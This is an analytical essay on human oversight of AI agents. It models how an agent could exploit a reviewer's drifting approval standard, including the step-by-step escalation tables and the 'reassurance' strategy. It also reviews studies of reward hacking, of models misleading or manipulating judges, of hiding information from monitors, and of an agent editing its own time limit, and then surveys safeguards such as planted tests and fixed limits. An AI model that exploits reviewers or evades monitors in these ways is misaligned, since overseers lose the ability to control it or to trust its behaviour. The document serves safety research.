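| The first review catches 13.6%, and each approval halves the chance of catching the next step | 24% |
| A fifth of reviewers catch 68% of dangerous actions, and the rest catch none | 20% |
| Each step looks routine, and people refuse it at the ordinary rate of 3% | 14% |
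| Each review catches 13.6%, but after a refusal the agent tries one alternative, which the reviewer judges afresh | 9% |

The 52% figure assumes that approving one step has no effect on the next review. But an approval could make the next one more likely, because the reviewer might use the last step as a reference point, want to be consistent, or get used to clicking "yes". If each approval halves the chance of catching the next step, the five reviews do little better than five independent reviews at the late-session rate.

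Independence also fails if some people are consistently more careful than others. Anthropic showed each tester only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a careful minority catches more than the rest. In the extreme case, 13.6% of people would catch every dangerous action and the rest would catch none, so five reviews by the same person would be no better than one.

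Sending each step to a different person would help with both problems, but the reviewers might still share weaknesses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who label data under similar conditions, with equally rare targets, can make the same mistakes. Adding more people then cancels fewer errors than one would expect.

Most harmful plans probably include steps that look harmless, and people catch those steps less often. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on each action separately approved only 21% of the agent's requests to post publicly that the user was traveling, but 88% of its requests to call the airport and confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for either action. Some participants may have welcomed the call, so those approvals weren't necessarily all mistakes.

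Hossain and colleagues separated violations that people could recognize from the request alone from those that depended on earlier steps. Among people whose prompts included the history of the task, 21% approved the first kind and 32% approved the second. The gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. These people also had far more information than an ordinary permission prompt provides.

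The calculation also assumes that a refusal ends the plan. Salerno and colleagues note that when a user denies permission, agents look for another way to do the task. That is often useful, but a user who objects to the purpose of an action may have to refuse it more than once. If the agent tries one alternative after each refusal, the plan fails only when the reviewer refuses both versions of some step, and the chance of stopping it drops from 52% to 9%. The 9% figure is probably too low, because a refusal should make the reviewer more suspicious of the second version.

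### How agent oversight differs from the earlier cases

NASA's reviewers usually had weeks between launches, while a programmer may have only seconds between approval prompts. The short gap could make gradual change easier to notice, because earlier commands may still be on the screen. But it also leaves little time for attention to recover, and students in the app-warning experiment seemed to recover only after a break of at least a day. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce material faster than people can properly review it, and that reviewers are usually also trying to get their own work done.

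The number of prompts limits how carefully anyone can read them. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds to judge a request with a short description and 39 seconds to judge one with a full log. At those speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with short descriptions or just over an hour with full logs. Few programmers would spend that long on prompts every day, so they will probably read less or turn the prompts off.

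When people turn the prompts off, their standards and attention no longer matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, a few of which were also among the 80, the prompt lacked the information the user needed.

Some agents also stop for human intervention before a long series of steps can build up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A path of small steps has less room to develop in ten steps, but someone who oversees many short tasks could still become habituated over a day.

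Many of an agent's actions are easy to undo, unlike a launch. A programmer who can restore a file with one command has good reason to approve edits freely, so some leniency that looks like drift may be sensible. It becomes dangerous if it carries over to irreversible actions, such as sending an email, which could happen because the approval prompt looks much the same.

Permission prompts are easy to refuse, which weakens the case for graduated commitment. But refusing several versions of the same action is tiring, and a programmer who would readily say no once may give in at the third attempt.

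People now also oversee agents in ways other than answering prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans in advance and redirecting an agent in the middle of a task. Under Claude Code's automated review, people answer prompts again if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. They will see fewer prompts, and a larger share will probably be risky. Fading attention should matter less in a short series, but people who haven't been following the agent's work may find it harder to judge what the next action would do.

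## Whether agents trained on approval would exploit drift

In the cases so far, nobody arranged the items to shift the reviewer's standard. O-ring damage got worse for physical reasons, and exam scripts came in whatever order the board sent them. Agents may be different, because developers can train them on reviewers' verdicts. If larger departures earn more reward and reviewers' limits shift toward what they have already approved, training could produce an agent that asks for a slightly larger departure each time, without any developer intending it.

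In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. In approval-based training, the reward depends on whether people approve of what the system does. An agent's internal parameters usually stay fixed while it works for a user, so any skill at handling reviewers would have to come from training. The agent could still apply that skill to a new reviewer, because it can read that reviewer's earlier verdicts in the session.

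### A small model of an approver

Let θ be an approver's reference point, which starts at 0, the original standard. The approver accepts a departure of size x if

x ≤ θ + δ

and after accepting it moves the reference point part of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + α(x − θ)

δ is the largest step beyond the reference point that the reviewer tolerates, and α is how closely the reference point follows what they accept. A reviewer with a fixed limit has α = 0. The reviewer with a moving limit in the first worked example has α = 1, because they compared each item with the last one they accepted.

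Suppose α = 0.5 and δ = 1, and the agent earns a reward of x for an approved action and nothing for a refused one. Its best immediate step is always to ask for θ + 1.

| Step | Reference point before | Largest departure the approver accepts | Reference point after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10th | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 20th | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10 |

The reference point moves by 0.5 at each step, so it has moved by 10 after 20 steps. The agent takes the largest reward available at each step without planning, and the drift is a side effect.

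Planning wouldn't help this agent, because the request that earns the most reward now also moves the reference point furthest. Planning helps only if the agent can give up some reward now for more tolerance later. Suppose the agent can use a step for reassurance, such as a long explanation of its safety checks, which earns no reward but raises θ by 1. Doing this once at the start gives up a reward of 1 and adds 0.5 to the reward for every later request, so the agent gains more than it loses if at least three requests follow. Over 20 steps, the best plan is to use the first six for reassurance.

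| What the agent does over 20 steps | Total reward | Final reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same request every time (x = 1) | 20 | 1 |
| Takes the best immediate step | 115 | 10 |
| Reassures for six steps, then takes the best immediate step | 143.5 | 13 |

Most of the drift happens without planning, so a training method that prevented long-term planning would leave most of it in place.

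The result depends on the reward rising with x. If every approved action earned the same reward, a harmless request would earn as much as a dangerous one, with less risk of refusal, and the agent would have no reason to seek larger departures. Departures must therefore bring some benefit besides approval, such as finishing the task sooner or pleasing a user who looks only at the result. The model also omits any tendency for reviewers to return to their original standard. If θ lost a tenth of its value at each step, the drift would level off at 5.

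### What training would have to supply

An agent could learn to take the largest step an approver allows. It could also learn to prepare the approver for a larger request, though that is harder to learn.

| Condition | To learn to take the largest step allowed | To learn to give up reward now for tolerance later |
|---|---|---|
| An approver whose state persists from one step to the next | needed, since otherwise nothing drifts | needed |
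| An episode long enough to contain the drift | needed for a large drift within one episode | needed, because the sacrifice and the payoff must both fall within it |
| Credit that reaches across steps | not needed | needed |
| Exploration that finds the pattern | the agent must sometimes ask for slightly more after an approval | the agent must sometimes make the sacrifice and then ask for more |

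Training assigns credit across steps when it makes an early action more likely because of a later reward. Without this, an agent would get no reward for offering reassurance and would learn to stop.

The agent must also learn through exploration to vary its requests over a session. If it makes the same request every time, it can ask for no more than 1, because the approver would refuse anything larger at the start and the reference point would never move. To earn 115 instead of 20, it must base its requests on the earlier verdicts, or at least on how long the session has lasted.

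Much approval-based training fails the first condition. Raters usually judge separate answers to unrelated questions, so an agent that loosened one rater's standard would rarely receive that rater's next judgment. A long coding session in which one user answers every prompt comes much closer to meeting all four conditions.

### Why a frozen reward model only partly helps

People are too slow to judge every action during training, so developers often collect a set of human ratings and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an action. If they then freeze the reward model and have it score each step separately, its standard can't change during an episode, no matter how many actions it has already approved. This corresponds to α = 0 in the approver model. The agent can still look for actions that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

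The ratings themselves may have drifted before the freeze. Suppose that a rater's limit rose steadily from 1 to 3 over the job and that the items came in random order. The rater refused departures of 2 in the first half and approved them in the second, so the reward model predicts approval about half the time. For any departure x between 1 and 3, the predicted approval rate is (3 − x)/2. An agent whose reward is x times that rate does best at x = 1.5, which is 50% above the original limit. The agent has no incentive to go further during an episode, but it has already been trained to exceed the original limit because the rater's standards drifted.

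Scoring each step separately matters as much as freezing the reward model. A frozen model that is given the whole session may have learned from its human examples that people tend to approve things similar to what they approved before, in which case its scores would still depend on earlier steps. Anthropic's command classifier made this kind of mistake when it treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

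Developers also collect new ratings as their systems change. If an agent's actions have become slightly bolder since the last round and raters judge them against recent examples, the next reward model will be more lenient than the last. Standards then drift from one training round to the next, much like the criteria drift among graders of AI output, and the change within any single episode is too small for anyone to notice.

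### Incentives to change the judge

Systems that learn from people's responses can improve their performance by giving better answers or by changing the people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when such systems learn to change the people. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it even though doing so would improve its performance. For example, a recommendation system might get more clicks by changing users' tastes but never learn to do so if it is trained only to get the next click.

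Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which a learner plays a game against its own previous move.

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Learner defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Learner cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point, like the reassurance step in the approver model. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many of the learners cooperated, although each learner's own training still used only the current reward.

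Q-learning, a simple method, failed even without a population. In three of five runs, a learner meant to consider only immediate reward settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It judged each move by the average reward that came with it, and it usually repeated its last move. Cooperating therefore mostly earned 0, the reward for cooperating twice in a row, while defecting mostly earned −0.5, the reward for defecting twice, so cooperation looked better.

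In a simulation of news recommendation, users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't learn to exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

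These simulations matter for approvers because developers choose between versions of their products. If a company kept whichever version of an agent had the highest approval after a month, it would be doing something like population-based training by hand. It could choose the version that had made its users more lenient, even if it had trained every version one step at a time.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

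### Which version of the approver should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a more general theory. Their models include a person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change and which determines how the person rates each action. The reference point in the approver model is a simple example. The sum that training maximizes then depends on whose ratings count:

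Real-time reward: Σₜ R(θₜ, action at t)

Initial reward: Σₜ R(θ₀, action at t)

With real-time reward, each action gets the rating the person gives at that moment. Carroll and colleagues show that this can reward a system for changing the person. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would like them if he became a believer. The system gets −100 for its first attempt to convert him and 100 for each later one, so its total reward for influencing him is positive from the third step on. They also consider cases where a person can change once and not change back. They prove that if the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, the best policy over a long enough period always involves changing them.

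An approver who drifts fits this description, because a loosened standard allows larger rewards at every later step.

Initial reward uses the ratings the person would have given at the start, which is roughly what a frozen reward model does. In the approver model, it would score a departure of 10 as a refusal however long the series had been. But the person may have had good reasons to change, and a system that follows their first opinions would ignore what they had learned since. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Fresh ratings may not solve the problem, since someone whose standard has already moved may endorse the new one.

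Shortening the period over which a system is rewarded has mixed effects. It removes incentives to seek delayed rewards, such as the incentive to convert Bob. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system rewarded over a short period has more incentive to use it. A long period might likewise better restrain an agent that pushed an approver's limit, if the approver eventually discovered the harm and stopped trusting the agent.

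Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. Each either allows some influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. No formula can therefore separate drift in reviewers' standards from justified learning, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method that removes the reward for preparing the ground. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate result. To keep the system useful on long tasks, an overseer also scores how much each action seems likely to help later. In simplified form, the two methods choose an action a at time t to maximize:

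Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(a) + expected future rewards

MONA: r(a) + A(a)

Here, r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must set A based on how the plan looks, without seeing how the action turns out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control its later rewards.

The MONA paper tested its method on multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes several coordinated steps. In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests, so that poor code could pass. With MONA, the first model earned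 less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

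In the third, a simple simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera.

The result depended heavily on the source of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. The hidden signals came back, because the model could now earn approval in the first step by steering the second.

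MONA would stop an agent from learning the six reassurance steps in the approver model, since they earn no reward when the agent takes them. If the approver liked the explanations enough to score them highly, they would earn reward immediately and the agent could learn them. But MONA would still let the agent learn to ask for θ + 1 every time, because each request is rewarded immediately. The reference point would still move by 10 in 20 steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent undesired actions that earn a high reward in a single step, and that an agent trained with it still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval. To stop the drift, the overseer would have to judge each request against a standard that earlier approvals didn't move.

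The overseers in these experiments were language models or computed values, not people, and neither kind gets used to what it has already approved unless someone designs it to. The experiments show that MONA can prevent planning across steps, but they don't test it with an approver whose standards drift. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, partly because it may stop them from finding good strategies that people wouldn't have foreseen.

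### Training on human approval

Two experiments from 2024 showed that training on approval can teach a model to take advantage of its judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of approval-based training, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

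The judges were real people, but the result could have occurred without any change in their standards. The models had become better at producing errors that people miss, which reduced the judges' sensitivity to errors, and a fresh judge would have made the same mistakes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. If only a few reviewers' standards drift easily, an agent could similarly learn to push only those reviewers, and a developer who looked at averages or typical sessions could miss it.

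Models also learn to exploit AI judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When they rewarded each investigation with its own score from the judge, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Asking the judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better. A judge who became uniformly more lenient would still rank the two in the same order, so comparisons may also give an agent less to gain from that kind of drift.

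*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one where they could tamper with the reward and one where they evaluated themselves. The models often found and used the loopholes without being told to. The need to discover a loophole through exploration is therefore a less reliable barrier than it might seem, at least when the loophole brings a quick reward.

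### Do models follow the grader or the user?

A model could get a high reward by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

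Two copies of the same model were trained on opposite sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the copy trained on the first set should break the promise more often.

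| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tested versions had received no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models also followed the grader more in choosing a programming style as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate open model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

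This is the best evidence that training can make a model sensitive to what its grader rewards, which an agent would need to track an approver whose standards drift. But the grader was automated and its supposed preferences stayed fixed during the task, so the models didn't have to notice a change in the grader, let alone cause one. The documents may also have affected behavior in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because they drew attention to honesty in general.

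*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, so the result doesn't overturn the original finding, but it does count against treating reward-seeking as an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

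One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training was. The forum post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety makes it dominate even if it starts out very rare. Researchers may soon be able to test such explanations with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically how training pressures make some traits more common and reports tests of the framework on several models.

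Asking for slightly more than the approver allowed last time could also work in many environments, whether the task involves files, money or email. Varied training might therefore favor this strategy over tricks that suit only one task, but only if the approvers' standards drift in those environments. Automated tests apply the same standard to every attempt, so an agent trained only on such tests would gain nothing from the strategy.

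### How likely is exploitation?

The case for expecting exploitation is strongest for the unplanned climb, which requires no long-term goal, deception or credit assignment across steps, and which MONA wouldn't prevent. An agent would only have to learn that a request slightly beyond the last approved one usually succeeds. Most current training lacks a persistent approver, but developers would supply one if they trained on records of long sessions with real users. An agent could learn the pattern without representing the approver's standard, so its written reasoning might contain nothing suspicious.

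One objection to the approver model is that it assumes lasting drift in reviewers' standards, which the human evidence leaves in doubt. If most reviewers' standards stay close to where they started, or return there after a break, there is little drift for an agent to learn to exploit. Reviewers also vary. An agent that asked for too much would be refused, and a refusal may make a reviewer more careful for a while, an effect the model leaves out.

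Agents may also have easier ways to get bad actions approved. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw without any gradual preparation, and an agent that could get that result at once would gain little from twenty careful steps. Training might sooner teach an agent to exploit tired reviewers late in a session, because it can learn from immediate reward alone that late requests succeed more often. Learning to send fifty harmless requests first would be harder, since training would have to credit those requests for an approval that came later.

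Another reason to doubt that agents would learn to prepare reviewers is that they may be reward-seekers, which Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes as systems that care only about the reward for their current actions. Such a system wouldn't give up reward now so that it or another copy could earn more later, but it would still take the largest step that the current reviewer allowed. Redwood Research considers systems of this general kind easier to defend against than ones that scheme towards a long-term goal, but also more likely to arise.

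An agent trained for long periods with approvers whose standards drift would probably learn to make gradually larger departures without planning to, provided that larger departures earned more reward. Today's agents are much less likely to have learned this from people, since so much of their training uses fixed tests or isolated ratings. Agents are even less likely to deliberately prepare a reviewer to accept larger departures, though Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that short-sighted training doesn't always prevent this.

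None of these experiments shows an agent learning to move a real person's standard in small steps. Wen and colleagues used real judges but didn't test whether the judges' standards moved. Krueger and colleagues' users did change, but they were simulated. Højmark and colleagues measured how models respond to a grader's preferences, not whether models try to change those preferences.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by training two copies of an agent in a harmless simulated task, the first with an approver whose α is 0 and the second with an approver whose α is 0.5. They would then pair both copies with real reviewers and check whether the second copy's requests grew after each approval. Showing exploitation would also require a change in the reviewers' verdicts, because an agent can reasonably take an approval as a sign of what the user wants and ask for more. The second copy would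 have moved its reviewers' standard if they accepted a final request that both the first copy's reviewers and a fresh group refused.

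## What keeps a standard in place

An agent gains nothing by taking small steps if its reviewer's standard doesn't change. Most of the evidence on how to keep reviewers reliable comes from airports, exam boards and breast-screening services, which have worked on the problem for decades. Much less comes from oversight of AI agents. The remedies address different problems, so one that helps a tired reviewer may do nothing for a reviewer whose standard has drifted.

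### Planting threats in airport luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns straight away whether they caught it. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports do this to about 1–4% of bags. The main purpose is to measure each screener's performance. But screeners also raise their criterion when threats are rare, and the added images should counteract this by making threats more common.

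In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the successful method inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, with feedback and a target in half the bags. Outside the bursts, people then missed no more targets than when targets were common. They also raised more false alarms and their sensitivity hardly changed, so the bursts had mostly lowered their criterion for reporting a target.

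The effect of a burst of targets fades within a few dozen items, but it lasted long enough to help newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how they searched several sets of bags, one of which contained many threats. They did better on that set and on the next, when threats were rare again.

Planted targets also reduce misses when they are scattered through a series. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones reduced misses about equally whether the extra trials were grouped together or scattered at random. False alarms were so rare throughout that the experiment can't show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

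But planted targets mainly help people find targets that look like them. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. In one of Wolfe's experiments, putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting destructive deletions among an agent's prompts might therefore do little to help a programmer notice a command that sends private data to a stranger.

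Feedback on planted faults should help, even though feedback on every item tends to make people more lenient when faults are rare. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback only during bursts use the bursts to judge how common targets are. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but they recommend feedback so that people see which targets they missed.

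Threat image projection seems to work as a measure of performance. Buser compared it with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint, and screeners who caught more projected threats also did better on these tests. A usable score requires about 100 projected threats per screener, which is enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but Buser recommends a more reliable score for decisions such as compulsory retraining. A programmer who answered 100 prompts a day, 2% of them planted, would need ten working weeks to see 100 planted prompts.

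Screeners can also learn to recognize the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw makes screeners look only slightly better than they are.

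Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that planting dangerous commands in a coding agent's prompts is practical, but each tester saw only one planted command. Nobody appears to have tested whether regular planting makes people better at overseeing agents. Regular planting would take some of their time, and they might resent being tested while they work.

An obvious planted fault tests only whether a reviewer is paying attention. A reviewer whose limit had moved from 10 to 18 would still refuse a planted command at 50. Planted faults have to lie close to the original limit to detect drift.

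### Seeding exam scripts

Exam boards plant items for which the right verdict is less obvious. *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), a post by Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, describes how senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking starts, agree a definitive mark for each of these "seeds" and decide how far a marker may depart from it. The board then mixes the seeds at random with the real marking, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*. *Marking of examination scripts*, from the exam board WJEC, says its examiners mark eight seeds for each question without seeing the senior examiner's mark.

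*Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that markers who stray too far from the standard may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Tes, an education magazine, adds that if a marker fails too many seeds on a question, the exam board may have someone else re-mark every answer to that question the marker has already marked. Airports can't recheck a screener's earlier bags in this way, because the bags have gone by the time the problem is found.

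Seeding checks directly for drift towards generosity or severity, because senior examiners set the correct marks before the marker started. However, the permitted margin can hide a consistent bias. If markers may be one mark out on each question, someone who is one mark too generous on all ten questions passes every seed and adds ten marks to a student's total. A board could catch this by checking whether a marker's errors mostly go the same way.

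The evidence that seeding works is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking in England became neither more nor less consistent between 2013 and 2017. Seeds could have kept markers steady, but there was no comparison group marking without them. No one appears to have tried seeding with people who oversee agents, which would mean planting borderline requests that a panel had already judged.

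### References that don't move

Senior examiners choose new seeds from each year's answers, so seeding holds markers to the senior examiners' standard for that year. If that standard drifts from one year to the next, the marks on the seeds will drift too. Anchor scripts, which are old answers that keep their original marks, can prevent this by letting each new group of markers compare its judgments with the first group's.

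Boards also check examiners against a reference before they begin marking. Cambridge International's *Producing assessments* says that examiners must first show that they apply the mark scheme in the same way as the principal examiner. But people may not use a reference even when they have one, and model essays did not remove the contrast effect in essay marking.

The original request is the natural anchor for an agent's user. If each prompt also showed the total departure from that request, with a limit of 10, the moving reviewer in the first worked example would refuse the seventh proposal, at 10.5. Comparing each proposal with the previous one is still useful because it exposes sudden jumps, such as from 1.5 to 9, that the total limit would allow.

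Showing the total corrects for a moving reference point by giving the reviewer a second one that is fixed. It can't correct inattention, since someone who approves a fifth of prompts unread will also approve a fifth of those that exceed the limit. But it does stop one lapse from leading to the next. When the reference point moves, a proposal approved by mistake becomes the basis for judging the next one. The next proposal is still over a fixed limit, however, so the chance that three in a row are approved unread is 0.2³, or 0.8%, though a single one could still delete a database.

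Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing this on people who oversee agents. They found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included the original instructions and a log of earlier events. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would also reduce unsafe approvals by a reviewer who had approved the earlier steps.

A written limit can also require a separate decision before anyone exceeds it. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle required one, but it failed partly because the manager who imposed the constraint could also waive it. Someone who doesn't need the work to continue should decide whether to exceed a limit.

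Claude Code's automated mode has a weaker version of this. Anthropic designed the mode's classifier never to approve actions it calls "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally. This separates the decision from routine approvals, but the same person still makes it and can change modes with just a keyboard shortcut.

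The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Even when fixed limits work, they block sensible exceptions along with bad ones. If people request exceptions every day, whoever reviews the requests may start approving them by habit too.

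### Breaks and rotation

A break can restore attention and weaken habituation, but there is no reason to expect it to reverse drift in a reviewer's standard. European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, after which they must rest for ten minutes or switch to another task. Buser tested this rule in a laboratory with 71 professional screeners, who each examined images for an hour with or without the breaks. The breaks made no difference to detection, which did not decline in either group, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

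In a four-month trial at an airport, Buser let 22 screeners keep screening for up to an hour if they felt able to. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their detection rate for projected threats fell over a session only when they were going through images quickly. A programmer who clicks through prompts to get on with the job may be more like those hurried screeners, but nobody seems to have tested breaks on people who approve an agent's commands.

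Rotation brings in a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier items, so it should help with a shifting reference point as well as tiredness. But newcomers need the original rules and some anchor items, or they will pick up the drifted standard from recent approvals. They also need time to understand the task, which makes frequent rotation inefficient for coding work. Rotation, too, seems untested for agents.

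### Second readers

Two people can judge the same item separately. At BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian screening service, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The benefit depends on how the service combines the verdicts. Suppose each reader catches 70% of faults, wrongly rejects 10% of sound items, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Who decides | Faults caught | Sound items rejected |
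|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 10% |
| Two readers, and either can reject | 91% | 19% |
| Two readers, and a third settles disagreements | 78% | 3% |

Letting either of two readers reject an item catches the most faults. Adding a third reader mainly reduces false alarms. Both gains shrink if the readers tend to make the same mistakes, and the evidence conflicts on whether they do. In Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too, and a pair did no better than its better member. But Becker and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which double reading reduced misses.

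Chen and Howe tested whether a screening service could make better use of the second reader's time. Volunteers either read the same images in pairs or read half as many each, with enough planted targets added that 44% of the images contained one. They looked for letters in one experiment and for blurred ovals resembling tumors in another. With planted targets, they found more of the real ones but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and showed no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the letter experiment, they also took longer to decide that an image was clear (22.8 seconds, against 13.5), so the workload wasn't really the same. With only seven pairs of readers in each experiment, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but Chen and Howe saw no case for a clinical trial.

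A second reader should not know the first reader's verdict. Someone who sees "approved" on the screen may lean towards agreeing, much as the exam supervisors in Baird and colleagues' study probably moved towards the marks they had seen.

Double reading at least doubles the labor, so it could make sense for an agent's irreversible actions but hardly for every command. No published trial appears to have tested it on people who approve agents' actions.

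### Fewer and larger decisions

Showing reviewers fewer prompts addresses fading attention and habituation, and it may also help by making faults a larger share of what they see. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and that a reviewer with a d′ of 2 considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. With the best criterion for that mixture, the reviewer catches about one of the ten. If a filter removes 900 harmless prompts, a tenth of the remaining prompts are dangerous, and the reviewer should catch between four and five of them. Even if the filter also wrongly lets two of the dangerous commands run without review, the reviewer should catch about three of the other eight.

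That calculation assumes that people adjust perfectly, but the evidence is less encouraging. In Baysari and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen fewer drug alerts were no more accurate on later ones. No study seems to have tested people on the same agent's work with and without the harmless prompts.

Reviewing a plan instead of each command also addresses the problem of a shifting reference point, because the reviewer sees the total departure from the standard at once. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code doesn't show that this works. A proper test would give some people a plan and others the same actions one at a time, with the same dangerous step in both.

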